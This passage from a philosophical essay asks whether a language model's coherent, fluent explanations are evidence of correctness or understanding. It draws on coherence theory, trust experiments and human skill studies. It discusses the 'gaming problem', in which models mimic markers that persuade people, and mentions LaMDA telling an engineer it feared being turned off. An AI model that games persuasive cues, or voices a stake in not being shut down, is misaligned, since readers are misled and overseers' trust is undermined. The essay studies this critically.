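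Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this leaves out some of the evidence. They argued that we should ask how probable the claims are *given that these people reported them*, and that a longer story can then be more probable than a shorter one. Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo: 10 penguins, 10 other flightless birds, 490 birds that fly and 490 flightless animals that aren't birds. Jane and Carl are each right 80% of the time. One says Tweety is a bird, and the other says it can't fly. The chance that Tweety is a flightless bird is then 7.5%, because it is much more likely that one of them has made a mistake. Rick then looks independently and says "penguin", which he would say of 80% of penguins and 1% of other animals. The chance that all three claims are true is now 76%.

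But suppose that Rick never saw Tweety. He heard Jane and Carl, noticed the conflict, and said "penguin" to resolve it. He would have said this whatever Tweety was, so his report is not evidence that Tweety is a penguin. The chance that all three claims are true is then 3.8%, which is half the chance that the story was true before he spoke, even though his report makes the story more convincing.

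A language model explaining a breakdown can easily do what this Rick did and add a claim because it fits the claims already on the page. Each added claim may be reasonable, but it also adds a chance of error. If an explanation makes five claims, each with a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The added claims don't make the main diagnosis less probable, but a reader who accepts all five is more likely to believe something false than one who accepts only the diagnosis.

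### Two impossibility results

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no definition of coherence based on the probabilities of the claims themselves can guarantee that more coherent stories are more likely to be true. This holds even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable.

A small example shows the idea behind their proof. Two stories, the red and the blue, each consist of three claims and have a 10% chance of being entirely true. In the red story there is a 30% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 60% chance that all three are. In the blue story there is a 90% chance that exactly two are false. A different witness then reports each claim. Let *r* be the probability that a witness asserts a false claim divided by the probability that she asserts a true one. The chance that the whole story is true is

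a₀ / (a₀ + a₁r + a₂r² + a₃r³),

where a₀ is the initial chance that no claim is false, a₁ the chance that exactly one is, and so on. With good witnesses (*r* = 0.2), the blue story wins by 74% to 61%, because it could be false only if two witnesses had made mistakes. With poor witnesses (*r* = 0.75), the red story wins narrowly, by 17.3% to 16.5%. A measure of coherence that looks only at the claims has to rank the stories in the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong about truth in at least one of them.

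Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005. In his model, two witnesses make the same claim, and we start out unsure how reliable they are and revise our opinion as they speak. He showed that for any measure of coherence that doesn't give every such agreement the same score, some initial probability of reliability makes the more coherent of two cases less likely to be true.

These theorems show that a more coherent set of claims isn't always more probable, but it may still be more probable in most cases. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, nearly all the established measures of coherence gave the higher score to the more probable set of claims most of the time. Claims that contradict one another, however, can't all be true. Incoherence is therefore a stronger reason to distrust an explanation than coherence is to trust one, especially when the whole explanation comes from a single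 source.

### A language model as a witness

Each token that a model produces depends on the text before it. If the model first attributes a fault to a stuck thermostat, its next sentences will tend to describe what a stuck thermostat does, whether or not the thermostat caused the fault. Their agreement with the first sentence is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. A model that reasons in steps may detect a contradiction and abandon its first guess, but a reader can't tell from the coherence of the final version whether the model considered a serious alternative.

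Asking the same question in a new conversation removes the influence of the earlier answer, but not that of the training text. If a mistake is common in that text, every new answer may contain it. This undermines the core of Lewis's argument, because the model then has one popular false story to repeat instead of a vast number to choose from. Ten matching answers show that the model isn't answering at random, but they cannot reveal an error that all ten share. Asking a model from a different developer is a better check, though its training text probably overlaps with the first model's.

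A measurement can change the probability that a diagnosis is correct in a way that further explanation from the model cannot, because the measurement's result depends on the engine. Suppose a model's diagnosis has brought the probability of a stuck thermostat to 40%, and the model then asks the owner to put the thermostat in hot water, where a working one opens. If the test gives the right result 95% of the time, a thermostat that stays shut raises the probability to about 93%, and one that opens lowers it to about 3%.

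Some tools are much less independent than this. A web search may return the same pages that the model learned from, and a temperature reading that fits the stuck thermostat may fit the broken pump equally well. A useful check has to distinguish between the rival explanations. Lipton describes how Ignaz Semmelweis did this in a nineteenth-century hospital where new mothers were contracting childbed fever, which was often fatal. Overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment were all coherent explanations. But nearly all the cases occurred in one of two maternity wards, so Semmelweis looked for a difference between the wards. He concluded that medical students, who examined women only in the ward with most of the cases, were carrying infection to them from autopsies. When he had the students disinfect their hands, the women there stopped contracting the fever.

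A model with access to tools can in principle check its explanations in the same way. It still has to choose the right test, report it accurately and give up the explanation if the result contradicts it. In Chacón Sartori's compiler experiment, models had measurements and still often gave coherent explanations that named the wrong mechanism.

### The feeling of understanding

If coherence is limited evidence of truth, it matters how readers respond to it. A good explanation often comes with a feeling that everything fits together. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that both scientists and lay people wrongly treat this feeling as a sign that an explanation is correct. The physician Galen presumably had this feeling when he traced melancholy to black bile, although his explanation was false.

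Trout attributes much of the feeling to two biases. Hindsight bias makes events seem more predictable once we know how they turned out. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. Three to six months after the trip, 84% showed the bias. An explanation usually arrives after the event, so people can credit it with making the event seem inevitable when knowing the outcome would have been enough. Psychologists have found that a person is *less* likely to help someone in trouble when more bystanders are present. Trout suggests telling a friend the opposite, because she may readily explain why that was obvious.

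The other bias is overconfidence. In a study by Fischhoff and others, people answered questions about causes of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right between 85% and 90% of the time. People also overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. Trout thinks the feeling of understanding does most harm by leading people to stop looking, because someone who feels that she understands has no reason to consider another explanation.

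Trout's figures also show that people were right more often when they were surer, although nowhere near as often as they believed. He also concedes that the feeling sometimes accompanies very secure explanations. The physicist Jean Perrin became almost certain that molecules existed after methods based on widely different phenomena gave matching values. His confidence was reasonable, because Lewis's argument about witnesses also applies to instruments.

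De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, replied to Trout by defending a pragmatic conception of understanding that does matter to knowledge. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Trout and de Regt both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. This suggests that a reader who feels she understands why the engine overheated can test that feeling by predicting what a thermostat stuck open would do and comparing her prediction with a real engine. Trout mentions research in which rigorous feedback of this general kind eliminated overconfidence, but he doubts that scientists, or anyone else, often get it.

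People who read a fluent model's output may need such feedback more than most. Downes (2017) reports Trout's claim, in a later book, that people like what is easy to process and that this ease strengthens their sense of understanding. Fluency can therefore sustain a completely mistaken view of the world.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much readers trust explanations of different lengths. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from subjects such as science and the humanities, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

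In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers scored these estimates by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which the participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So the models' internal states held useful information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

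The second experiment varied the explanations for another 179 participants. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. Different participants saw the same question in different styles, so the questions can't account for the differences between styles.

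Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference. This is a direct problem for anyone who treats an explanation as evidence that an answer is correct.

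The experiment is weaker evidence of how much people overestimate models in general. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants may have expected better because chatbots usually do better on the questions people ask them. The models are also old now. Neither point explains why longer explanations would raise participants' confidence. The 2026 study of skin diagnosis also found that explanations swayed lay people towards wrong answers as well as right ones.

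Most participants also had no independent way to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked at what happens when the wording matches the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appears when the model assigns its answer a low probability. They selected the judgements from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match, rather than running a new experiment. In these judgements, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, since knowing that a model's confidence is low doesn't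 tell a reader which answer is right.

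## What the covariation assumption claims and how it supports the inference

Even after a reader has checked an explanation and found it correct, the inference to understanding still needs step 3, the claim that correct explanation and effective action covary in agents of the relevant kind. This means that the two tend to be present together and absent together. A mechanic fits this description if she repairs most of the cars whose faults she explains correctly and fails to repair most of the ones she misdiagnoses.

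Step 3 concerns correct explanations, not coherent ones. If all of a mechanic's explanations are coherent, coherence can't covary with whether her repairs succeed, because it is present when they fail too. Chacón Sartori treats coherence as constant in this way because the answer format in his experiments made the models set out consistent reasoning every time.

### Counting the cases

Here is an invented record of one mechanic's last 100 cars.

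| | Explanation correct | Explanation incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair works | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Repair fails | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

When her explanation is correct, the repair works in 56 cases out of 70, or 80%. When it is incorrect, the repair works in only 14 out of 30, or 47%. Statisticians often measure the strength of such a link with the phi coefficient. If *a* and *b* are the two numbers in the top row and *c* and *d* the two below them, leaving out the totals, then

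φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Phi is 1 if the mechanic's explanation and repair are always either both right or both wrong. It is 0 if her repairs are equally likely to work whether or not her explanation is correct, and negative if they are more likely to work when it is incorrect. Here it is (56 × 16 − 14 × 14) / 2,100, or about 0.33. If every repair worked, the formula would divide by zero, because there would be no failed repairs to compare with the successful ones.

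The totals alone do not determine phi. This mechanic repairs 70% of cars and explains 70% of faults correctly, and all the following records share those two rates:

| Record | Both right | Only the repair | Only the explanation | Neither | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agreement | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| The mechanic above | 56 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 0.33 |
| No connection | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
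| Least possible overlap | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | −0.43 |

Unequal rates don't rule out covariation either. Suppose another mechanic repairs 80 cars out of 100 but explains only 50 faults correctly, all in cars she repairs. Her phi is 0.5. The gap between her two rates only prevents phi from reaching 1. This matters for Chacón Sartori's argument because his main results are separate success rates for actions and explanations, which don't show how often the two occurred together.

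### Four kinds of covariation

The mechanic's record concerns single cases handled by one agent. People who say that explaining and acting go together may mean any of four things:

- Across agents: those who explain better also act better.
- Across subjects: an agent acts better in the subjects that it explains better.
- Across cases: within one subject, an agent tends to succeed in the particular cases that it explains correctly.
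- Under training: improving an agent's explanations also improves its actions, or the other way round.

Correct explanations and successful repairs can be correlated across a group of agents without being correlated within any one of them. For example, an expert might repair 90% of cars and explain 90% of faults correctly, while an apprentice manages 30% of each. The expert's repairs fail only when a new part is defective, which is unrelated to her explanation, so they work 90% of the time whether or not she explained the fault correctly. The apprentice's repairs work 30% of the time either way. Phi is 0 for each of them, but 0.375 if we pool their records for 100 cars each. A customer who doesn't know which of them she is talking to has more reason to expect the repair to work if the explanation is correct, because three-quarters of correct explanations come from the expert. If she already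 knows she is talking to the expert, a correct explanation gives her no further reason to expect the repair to work.

Two abilities can also covary across agents without covarying under training. Suppose a garage owner notices that the mechanics who write the clearest, most accurate reports also repair the most cars, because experience has improved both. He sends everyone on a report-writing course. The reports improve but the repairs don't, and he can no longer use the reports to pick out his best mechanics. Chen and colleagues connect this kind of problem with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They say that performance on a measure becomes poor evidence of understanding when developers optimise a system for it. Training on raters' preferences resembles the writing course when raters reward a good explanation without testing what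 the model can do with it.

Chacón Sartori's claim that the relationship "inverts" is based on a comparison of two subjects. Actions succeeded more often in one and explanations more often in the other, which counts against covariation across subjects. It doesn't show whether successful actions and successful explanations went together from case to case within either subject. The comparison also has only two subjects, and any two that differ on both measures must show either a perfect match or a perfect reversal. He accepts that this establishes only that an inversion is possible, not that it is common.

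The kind of covariation the inference needs depends on its conclusion. An employer choosing between applicants can rely on covariation across agents. Someone who wants to know whether an agent understands why a particular engine overheated needs covariation across cases, or at least across subjects narrow enough to separate cooling systems from gearboxes. Long experience of good and bad students is mostly evidence of covariation across agents.

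### How covariation makes an explanation evidence

In the first mechanic's record, she explained the fault correctly in 80% of the repairs that worked (56 of 70) and 47% of those that failed (14 of 30). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7, and learning that her explanation is correct raises the chance that the repair will work from 70% to 80%. Correct explanations are more common among successes than among failures exactly when *ad* is greater than *bc*, which is also when phi is positive. A correct explanation is therefore evidence of effective action when, and only when, the covariation is positive. But if she always explains coherently, a customer who hears a coherent explanation and can't check whether it is correct should still put the chance at 70%.

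An explanation can be evidence of understanding in the same way. Let U be the claim that an agent understands, and E the observation that it gives a good explanation. Both can be true of an agent in only one way, so P(U and E) equals P(E | U) × P(U), and it also equals P(U | E) × P(E). Dividing by P(E), and splitting P(E) into the agents who understand and those who don't, gives Bayes' rule:

P(U | E) = P(E | U)P(U) / [P(E | U)P(U) + P(E | not-U)P(not-U)].

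Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 agents understand a subject, and that 90% of those who understand it give a good explanation, compared with 10% of those who don't. This gives 90 good explanations from agents who understand and 10 from agents who don't. A good explanation therefore raises the probability that an agent understands from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose that 95% of the agents who understand give a good explanation, but so do 80% of those who don't. Then 95 of the 175 good explanations come from agents who understand, so the probability rises only to about 0.54. The agents who understand have become slightly better at explaining, but a good explanation is weaker evidence because most of the others can now give one too. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 9 to about 1.2, and it would take 13 independent explanations with that ratio to reach 0.90 again. Explanations from a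 single model are unlikely to be independent.

In the second group, a failure to explain well is still more informative than a good explanation. Only 25 agents fail, and 5 of them understand, so a failure lowers the probability of understanding from 0.5 to 0.20.

The likelihood ratio also helps with a dispute about whether to hold machines to the same standard as people and animals. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) discusses two views about tests of whether someone can represent another person's beliefs, and neither seems right to me. On the "duck test" view, results that persuade us in infants or apes should persuade us equally in an artificial agent. On the "axiomatic rejection" view, no behaviour could settle whether such an agent has the ability. I think a test result should count for less in a machine if machines without the ability pass more often than people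 without it do, and we can investigate whether they do. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, and note that this score might not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam tests in law students.

### One grasp or a shared text

Even strong covariation doesn't show what produces it. According to step 4, the best account is that a single grasp of the matter lies behind both the explanation and the action. Suppose an agent meets 200 faults and grasps half of them. It repairs 90% of the faults it grasps and correctly explains 90% of them. For the other faults, both rates are 20%. If nothing else links repair and explanation, the agent will on average get both right in 85 cases, only the repair in 25, only the explanation in 25 and neither in 65. Phi is about 0.49. If we replace "grasps the fault" with "has read a page that gives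 the repair and the reason for it" and keep the percentages, all four counts stay the same, so no table of this kind can distinguish grasp from a shared text.

An agent's move and its explanation of that move could also come from different parts of the text it was trained on. Chacón Sartori suggests something like this for his experiments with compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. He proposes that the training text supplies rules of thumb that often work, such as unrolling small nested loops, while general knowledge of the subject supplies a story about why they work. He offers this only as a possible explanation.

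Errors can help distinguish these possibilities. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. Her definition and her haikus will all be wrong in the same way, because one mistaken belief produces them. If a model's definition and poems came from separate texts, we would expect their errors not to match. Matching errors are evidence of a common source, but that source might still be a single page, like the trainee's manual.

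New cases are a better test of whether an agent has more than the words of an explanation. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. One possible reason is that the tutor has been reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers. Language models seem to do something similar with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even when researchers changed the riddle so that the mother had died in the crash.

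That looks like recall, but a single failure doesn't show that an agent always relies on recall. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. It is also unclear how new a case has to be. Changing the names in a puzzle is clearly not enough. Questions written after a model's training are the best available safeguard, but a new question can still closely resemble an old one.

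A stronger test would change one fact that matters. A tester could tell the agent that an engineer has fitted this car with an experimental thermostat that opens when the engine is cold and closes when it is hot, then ask what will happen on a long climb and what to do about it. Someone who understands how cooling works can use the new fact to answer both questions, while someone relying on a page about ordinary cars would get both wrong. If the agent's explanation changes correctly but its advice stays the same, the two probably don't come from the same understanding. An invented machine would be better still, because nobody has written about it.

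Researchers can also look inside the model. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), models sometimes stop relying on memorised facts and develop a compact "circuit" that connects them. Such a circuit is a good candidate for the single grasp in step 4. The paper also reports that models, unlike people, run several different mechanisms in parallel, so a model could have the circuit and still take a particular explanation from memory. Researchers would therefore have to find the circuit and show that it produced both the explanation and the action.

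### The gaming problem

Andrews and Birch, philosophers who study animal minds, describe a similar difficulty with evidence of sentience, the capacity to feel. In *What has feelings?* (2023; also carried by YFile, 2023), they discuss LaMDA, a Google language model that told an engineer it had a deep fear of being turned off. In people, such reports are evidence of feelings. But LaMDA's training text contained a vast amount of human writing about feelings, including which descriptions other people find believable. Andrews and Birch use the term *gaming problem* for the difficulty that systems that aren't sentient can use human-generated data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people of sentience, even without any intention to deceive.

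Their example of gaming without language is a robotic patient at Imperial College London, which makes pained faces when someone presses on it, so that doctors can learn how hard to press. The robot only converts pressure into an expression modelled on a human one, so the expression is not evidence of pain. By contrast, an octopus that nurses a wound and avoids the place where it was hurt could not have learned from human writing that scientists count these as signs of pain.

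Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, makes the point in a way that fits the likelihood ratio. Looking for many different markers, as scientists do with animals, works only if the whole set is much more likely with sentience than without it. That assumption fails for a system that has information about the criteria, which he compares to a company that knows what consumers take as signs of eco-friendliness and fakes them.

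Andrews and Birch write about sentience, but their argument extends naturally to explanation, because a model's training text also contains teachers' comments, corrections and forum replies that show which explanations people accept. Training on this text, like training on raters' preferences, should make good explanations more common among agents that don't understand. In the illustrative numbers, this is the change from 10% to 80%.

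The extension has limits, because we can check an explanation of an engine against the engine, whereas a machine can produce a sentence about pain without feeling any, and nobody can check the sentence against the pain. If the engine is unfamiliar enough, explaining it correctly may require some representation of how its parts depend on one another. The gaming problem therefore applies most strongly to qualities a reader can judge from the text alone, such as coherence and a confident tone, and much less to correct answers about cases the text doesn't cover.

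I also think Andrews and Birch go too far when they conclude that a marker that can be gamed provides no evidence, at least if we apply their argument to explanation. That would be true only if agents with and without understanding produced the marker equally often. If 95% of agents with understanding and 80% of agents without it give a good explanation, the explanation is still weak evidence of understanding.

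### Learning from text

Most people who know why the planets orbit the Sun learned it from a book or from someone who had read one, and we don't conclude that they fail to understand it. So even if a model's explanations come from its training text, a critic can't infer from this alone that understanding plays no part in producing them.

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for an argument of this type. First, the account of where a behaviour came from must compete with the claim that the agent has the capacity, so that accepting one means rejecting the other. Second, it must be the better explanation. They argue that "it was trained to predict the next token" often fails the first condition. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a logic problem, and a model might learn to make the prediction by learning to solve the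 logic problem. They accept that the two accounts plausibly compete when a model reports conscious experiences, because the reports in its training text may fully explain how it can produce its own.

They also point out that the account based on training is compatible with both shallow pattern-matching and a general ability to reason, so it predicts very little about whether the model will cope when someone changes the problem. The real rival to a single grasp is therefore the more specific claim that the model is repeating a stored move and a stored reason, and that claim predicts failure on unfamiliar cases. Keller and Eisenmann cite growing evidence that language models generalise beyond their training data, and conclude that it is premature to dismiss the possibility that these models understand. I agree, but evidence that a model generalises in some tasks doesn't show that it did so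 when it explained this engine.

The comparison with human readers defeats the argument that learning from text rules out understanding, but it doesn't make a model's explanation as informative as a person's. A student who understands nothing about engines would have to memorise a separate explanation for every question the examiner might ask, and few could do this for a whole course. A language model can retain far more text, so it is much more likely than the student to give a good explanation without understanding.

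## Whether skill and correct explanation go together in people

The belief that people who explain a task well also do it well comes from ordinary experience, much of it in classrooms and workplaces. Psychologists have tested this belief in several ways, and whether it holds depends a good deal on the task and how people learned it.

Philosophers had earlier doubted that skill and correct explanation go together. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is true. If a chess player had to consult a rule before every intelligent move, consulting the rule would be another act she could do well or badly, so she would need a further rule for that, and so on without end. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we recognise a friend's face in a crowd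 but usually cannot say how.

Ryle's argument counts against the idea that all intelligent action begins with a rule. But a player who consults no rule during the game may still be able to state one afterwards, so the argument leaves open how often people have skill without a correct explanation, or the reverse.

### Running a sugar factory

In 1984 the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the manager chose how many workers to employ, and the computer showed how much sugar they had made. She had to keep the output as close as possible to a target of 9,000 tons. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind the factory:

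Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Here Pₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output, and Wₜ is the number of workers in hundreds. All three values range from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also randomly raises or lowers the output by 1,000 tons.

The factory is confusing to manage, even though its equation is short. If the last output was 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers, output jumps to 12,000 tons (2 × 9 − 6 = 12). If she then keeps the same 900 workers, it falls back to 6,000. To reach the target, she needs to set the number of workers, in hundreds, halfway between the last output and the target, both in thousands of tons. After 6,000 tons the halfway point is 7.5, so she should hire 700 or 800 workers, which would give 8,000 or 10,000 tons. Berry and Broadbent counted both outputs as on target.

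They found that practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. Across the conditions, nine of the ten correlations between control and answers were negative, so people who ran the factory better tended to answer slightly worse. Only one of the ten correlations was statistically significant, but the average correlation was also significant.

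Buchner, Funke and Berry later tested a less dramatic explanation. The questions asked what output would follow from a given output and workforce. A good manager soon reaches 9,000 tons and stays nearby, so she sees little of how the factory behaves at other outputs. A bad manager gets outputs across the whole range and may learn more of the answers by accident.

Buchner and colleagues gave 38 students at the University of Bonn two blocks of 30 turns, followed by 12 questions. The students were on target in about nine turns of the second block and answered about five questions correctly, when guessing would have produced about three. The researchers also counted how many different changes of state each student had seen, each consisting of an output, a workforce and the output that followed. They then used a statistical procedure to separate ten students, most of whom had learned either very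 little or a great deal, from the 28 in between.

| Correlation in the second block | All 38 | The 28 in between | The other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and answers | −0.10 | −0.73 | 0.61 |
| Changes seen and control | −0.40 | −0.67 | 0.09 |
| Changes seen and answers | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The top row needs caution because the procedure sorted the students by their control and answer scores, which could have produced much of the difference between the groups. The sorting didn't use the number of changes they had seen, so the −0.67 and 0.64 are better evidence that good managers answered badly because they had seen fewer changes.

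A second experiment, with 81 students, fitted this explanation less well. Students who had to reach a new target in each block saw more of the factory, an average of 39.5 different changes against 31.1 for those who kept one target. If the explanation were right, they should have answered more questions correctly, but they answered fewer, 8.2 out of 24 against 9.7. So people's ability to answer questions about the factory cannot depend only on what they see of it.

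People's goals also matter. Geddes (1997), in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, used another of Berry and Broadbent's tasks, in which people interact with a simulated person whose mood ranges from very rude to loving. People told to look for the pattern, rather than aim for a particular mood, could work out the rule and state it. Those who aimed for a mood seemed to store individual moves and their results, much as LOOK-UP stores distances. They could apply what they had learned only to a very similar task, while people who looked for the pattern could also apply it to a less similar task if it was no more complex. Geddes also tested whether the results differed because the two groups had seen different moves, and concluded that this was not the reason.

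People can become skilled at the same task with or without being able to explain it correctly. Buchner and colleagues also expected this, since someone who discovers the equation can use it both to run the factory and to answer the questions. The negative correlations come from people who have learned to run the factory without discovering the equation.

### Asking people what they know

Some people may know more than their answers show because the experimenter asked them badly. *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) reviews experiments in which people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings do too. In one experiment, participants judged 63% of strings correctly, against 50% for guessing. They then described their rules as fully as they could, but when the researchers applied those rules to the same task, only 53% of the judgments were correct.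 The participants had evidently used something they left out of their descriptions.

In a different experiment, Dulany and others asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. These marks predicted how well people classified the strings, with no significant error. People can therefore sometimes point to the part of a string they are using even if they can't describe it. Dienes and Berry report that David Shanks and Mark St John reviewed such evidence in 1994 and concluded that nobody had yet satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning.

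What people could explain matters more here than whether their knowledge was unconscious. An examiner who says "tell me how this works" gets the account that gives 53%, not the marks on the letters. If she wants to know what a person has grasped, questions about particular cases will often be fairer than a request for a general explanation.

### Catching a ball

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, found that people who can catch a high ball cannot report how they decide whether to move forwards or backwards. They rely on the angle at which they look up at the ball, but most people asked to imagine a catch could not describe how that angle changes.

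A little geometry shows why the angle is useful. Suppose the fielder is already standing where the ball will arrive, the ball starts at her eye level and there is no air resistance. Let *T* be the total time of flight, *v* the ball's horizontal speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. After time *t*, the ball's height above her eyes is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), and its horizontal distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*). Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the angle:

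tan α = *gt* / 2*v*

The tangent grows steadily until she catches the ball, so she looks higher and higher even while the ball is coming down. If the ball is going to drop in front of her, her gaze will rise and then fall. If it is going over her head, the tangent will grow faster and faster. She can reach the right place by running so that her gaze keeps rising steadily enough, without working out where the ball will land.

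A fielder could catch well while holding the natural but mistaken belief that her gaze should come down with the ball, as long as she didn't run according to it. An examiner who relied on her explanation would badly underestimate her skill.

Fielders may still need factual knowledge. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes the view, common among twentieth-century writers on the subject, that being skilled at an activity is independent of knowing facts about it. A fielder presumably knows that the ball will come down and which side she is playing for, but she can know this without knowing how her gaze moves.

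### Improving a wheel

People also inherit techniques that nobody involved can fully explain. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues had a succession of participants improve a wheel that rolled down a sloping track (*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, 2019). CNRS, the French national research organisation, explains that participants could slide four weights along the spokes, and that the wheel went faster when the weights were closer to the axis and accelerated more when its centre of mass was higher.

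Moving the weights inwards makes the wheel faster because less of the energy goes into spinning it. By conservation of energy, a balanced wheel that rolls down a height *h* without slipping reaches a speed of √(2*gh* / (1 + *k*)), where *k* is larger when more of the mass is far from the axis. Reducing *k* from 0.8 to 0.5 makes the wheel about 10% faster.

Each participant could build on earlier participants' wheels. To measure understanding, the researchers showed people ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel would be quicker. Five pairs differed in how far the weights were from the axis and five in the centre of mass. The wheels improved over generations of participants, but understanding did not.

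Participants were tested on their predictions, so difficulty putting knowledge into words can't explain their poor scores. On Woodward's account, understanding means knowing what would happen if things were different. By that standard, later participants had better wheels but no better understanding of why the wheels worked.

Letting participants pass on their theories did not noticeably change how fast the wheels improved. Most of the theories were simplistic and concerned one salient factor. They also narrowed what the next participants tried, which affected what they came to understand. An incorrect explanation can therefore do some harm even while the technique improves.

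In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the study, replies that imperfect understanding is still understanding. He points out that participants avoided changes that would have reduced both speed and acceleration. This is a fair objection to the claim that they were working blindly, but it doesn't show that skill and understanding improve together, since the wheels kept improving while participants' understanding did not.

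### Solving physics problems

Unlike fielders, physics students have been taught the explanation. Even so, Kim and Pak (2002) found in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* that students in Korea kept common misconceptions after extensive practice, and that those who had solved more problems understood the concepts little better.

A student can calculate a lorry's acceleration from the force on it and still believe that a lorry that hits a car pushes harder on the car than the car pushes back. Many textbook problems don't reveal this mistake because the student only has to recognise which formula to use. If answering correctly counts as skill, students can gain that skill through practice without being able to explain the physics correctly.

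Studies of how students learn from worked examples support the assumption better. In *Self-explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) recorded eight students thinking aloud as they studied solutions to mechanics problems, then had them solve problems themselves. By "self-explanations" they meant explanations of the physics that students gave themselves, not accounts of their own behaviour. The students who solved problems well had given many more of these explanations, which often added the conditions under which a step was correct.

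A solution might include the step that the tension in a rope equals the weight of the block hanging from it. A student who adds "because the block isn't accelerating" has learned when the step applies, so she won't use it for a block in a lift that is speeding up. Her explanation contains what she needs to solve a different problem, so we would expect explaining and solving to go together.

The result, from only eight students, could simply mean that abler students do more of both. Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown (1995) tested whether explaining helps by taking 24 university students who were new to programming and training some of them in the strategies that successful students had used. The trained students improved more at both programming and explaining, whereas the garage owner's report-writing course did not make skill and explanation improve together. However, the training also covered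 how students monitored and managed their own learning, so explaining may not account for all of the improvement in programming.

### Finding out by having to explain

Explaining can also show people that they understand less than they thought. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and crossbows. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found much less of it when people judged their knowledge of facts, procedures such as baking a cake, or the plots of films.

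Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise say that adults recognise the illusion by giving explanations. This suggests that explaining something tests whether a person understands it. Someone who doesn't know how the needle of a sewing machine catches the lower thread will usually get stuck at that part of the explanation, and notice. In terms of the likelihood ratio, people who don't understand a complicated device rarely explain it well, so a good explanation is strong evidence that they understand.

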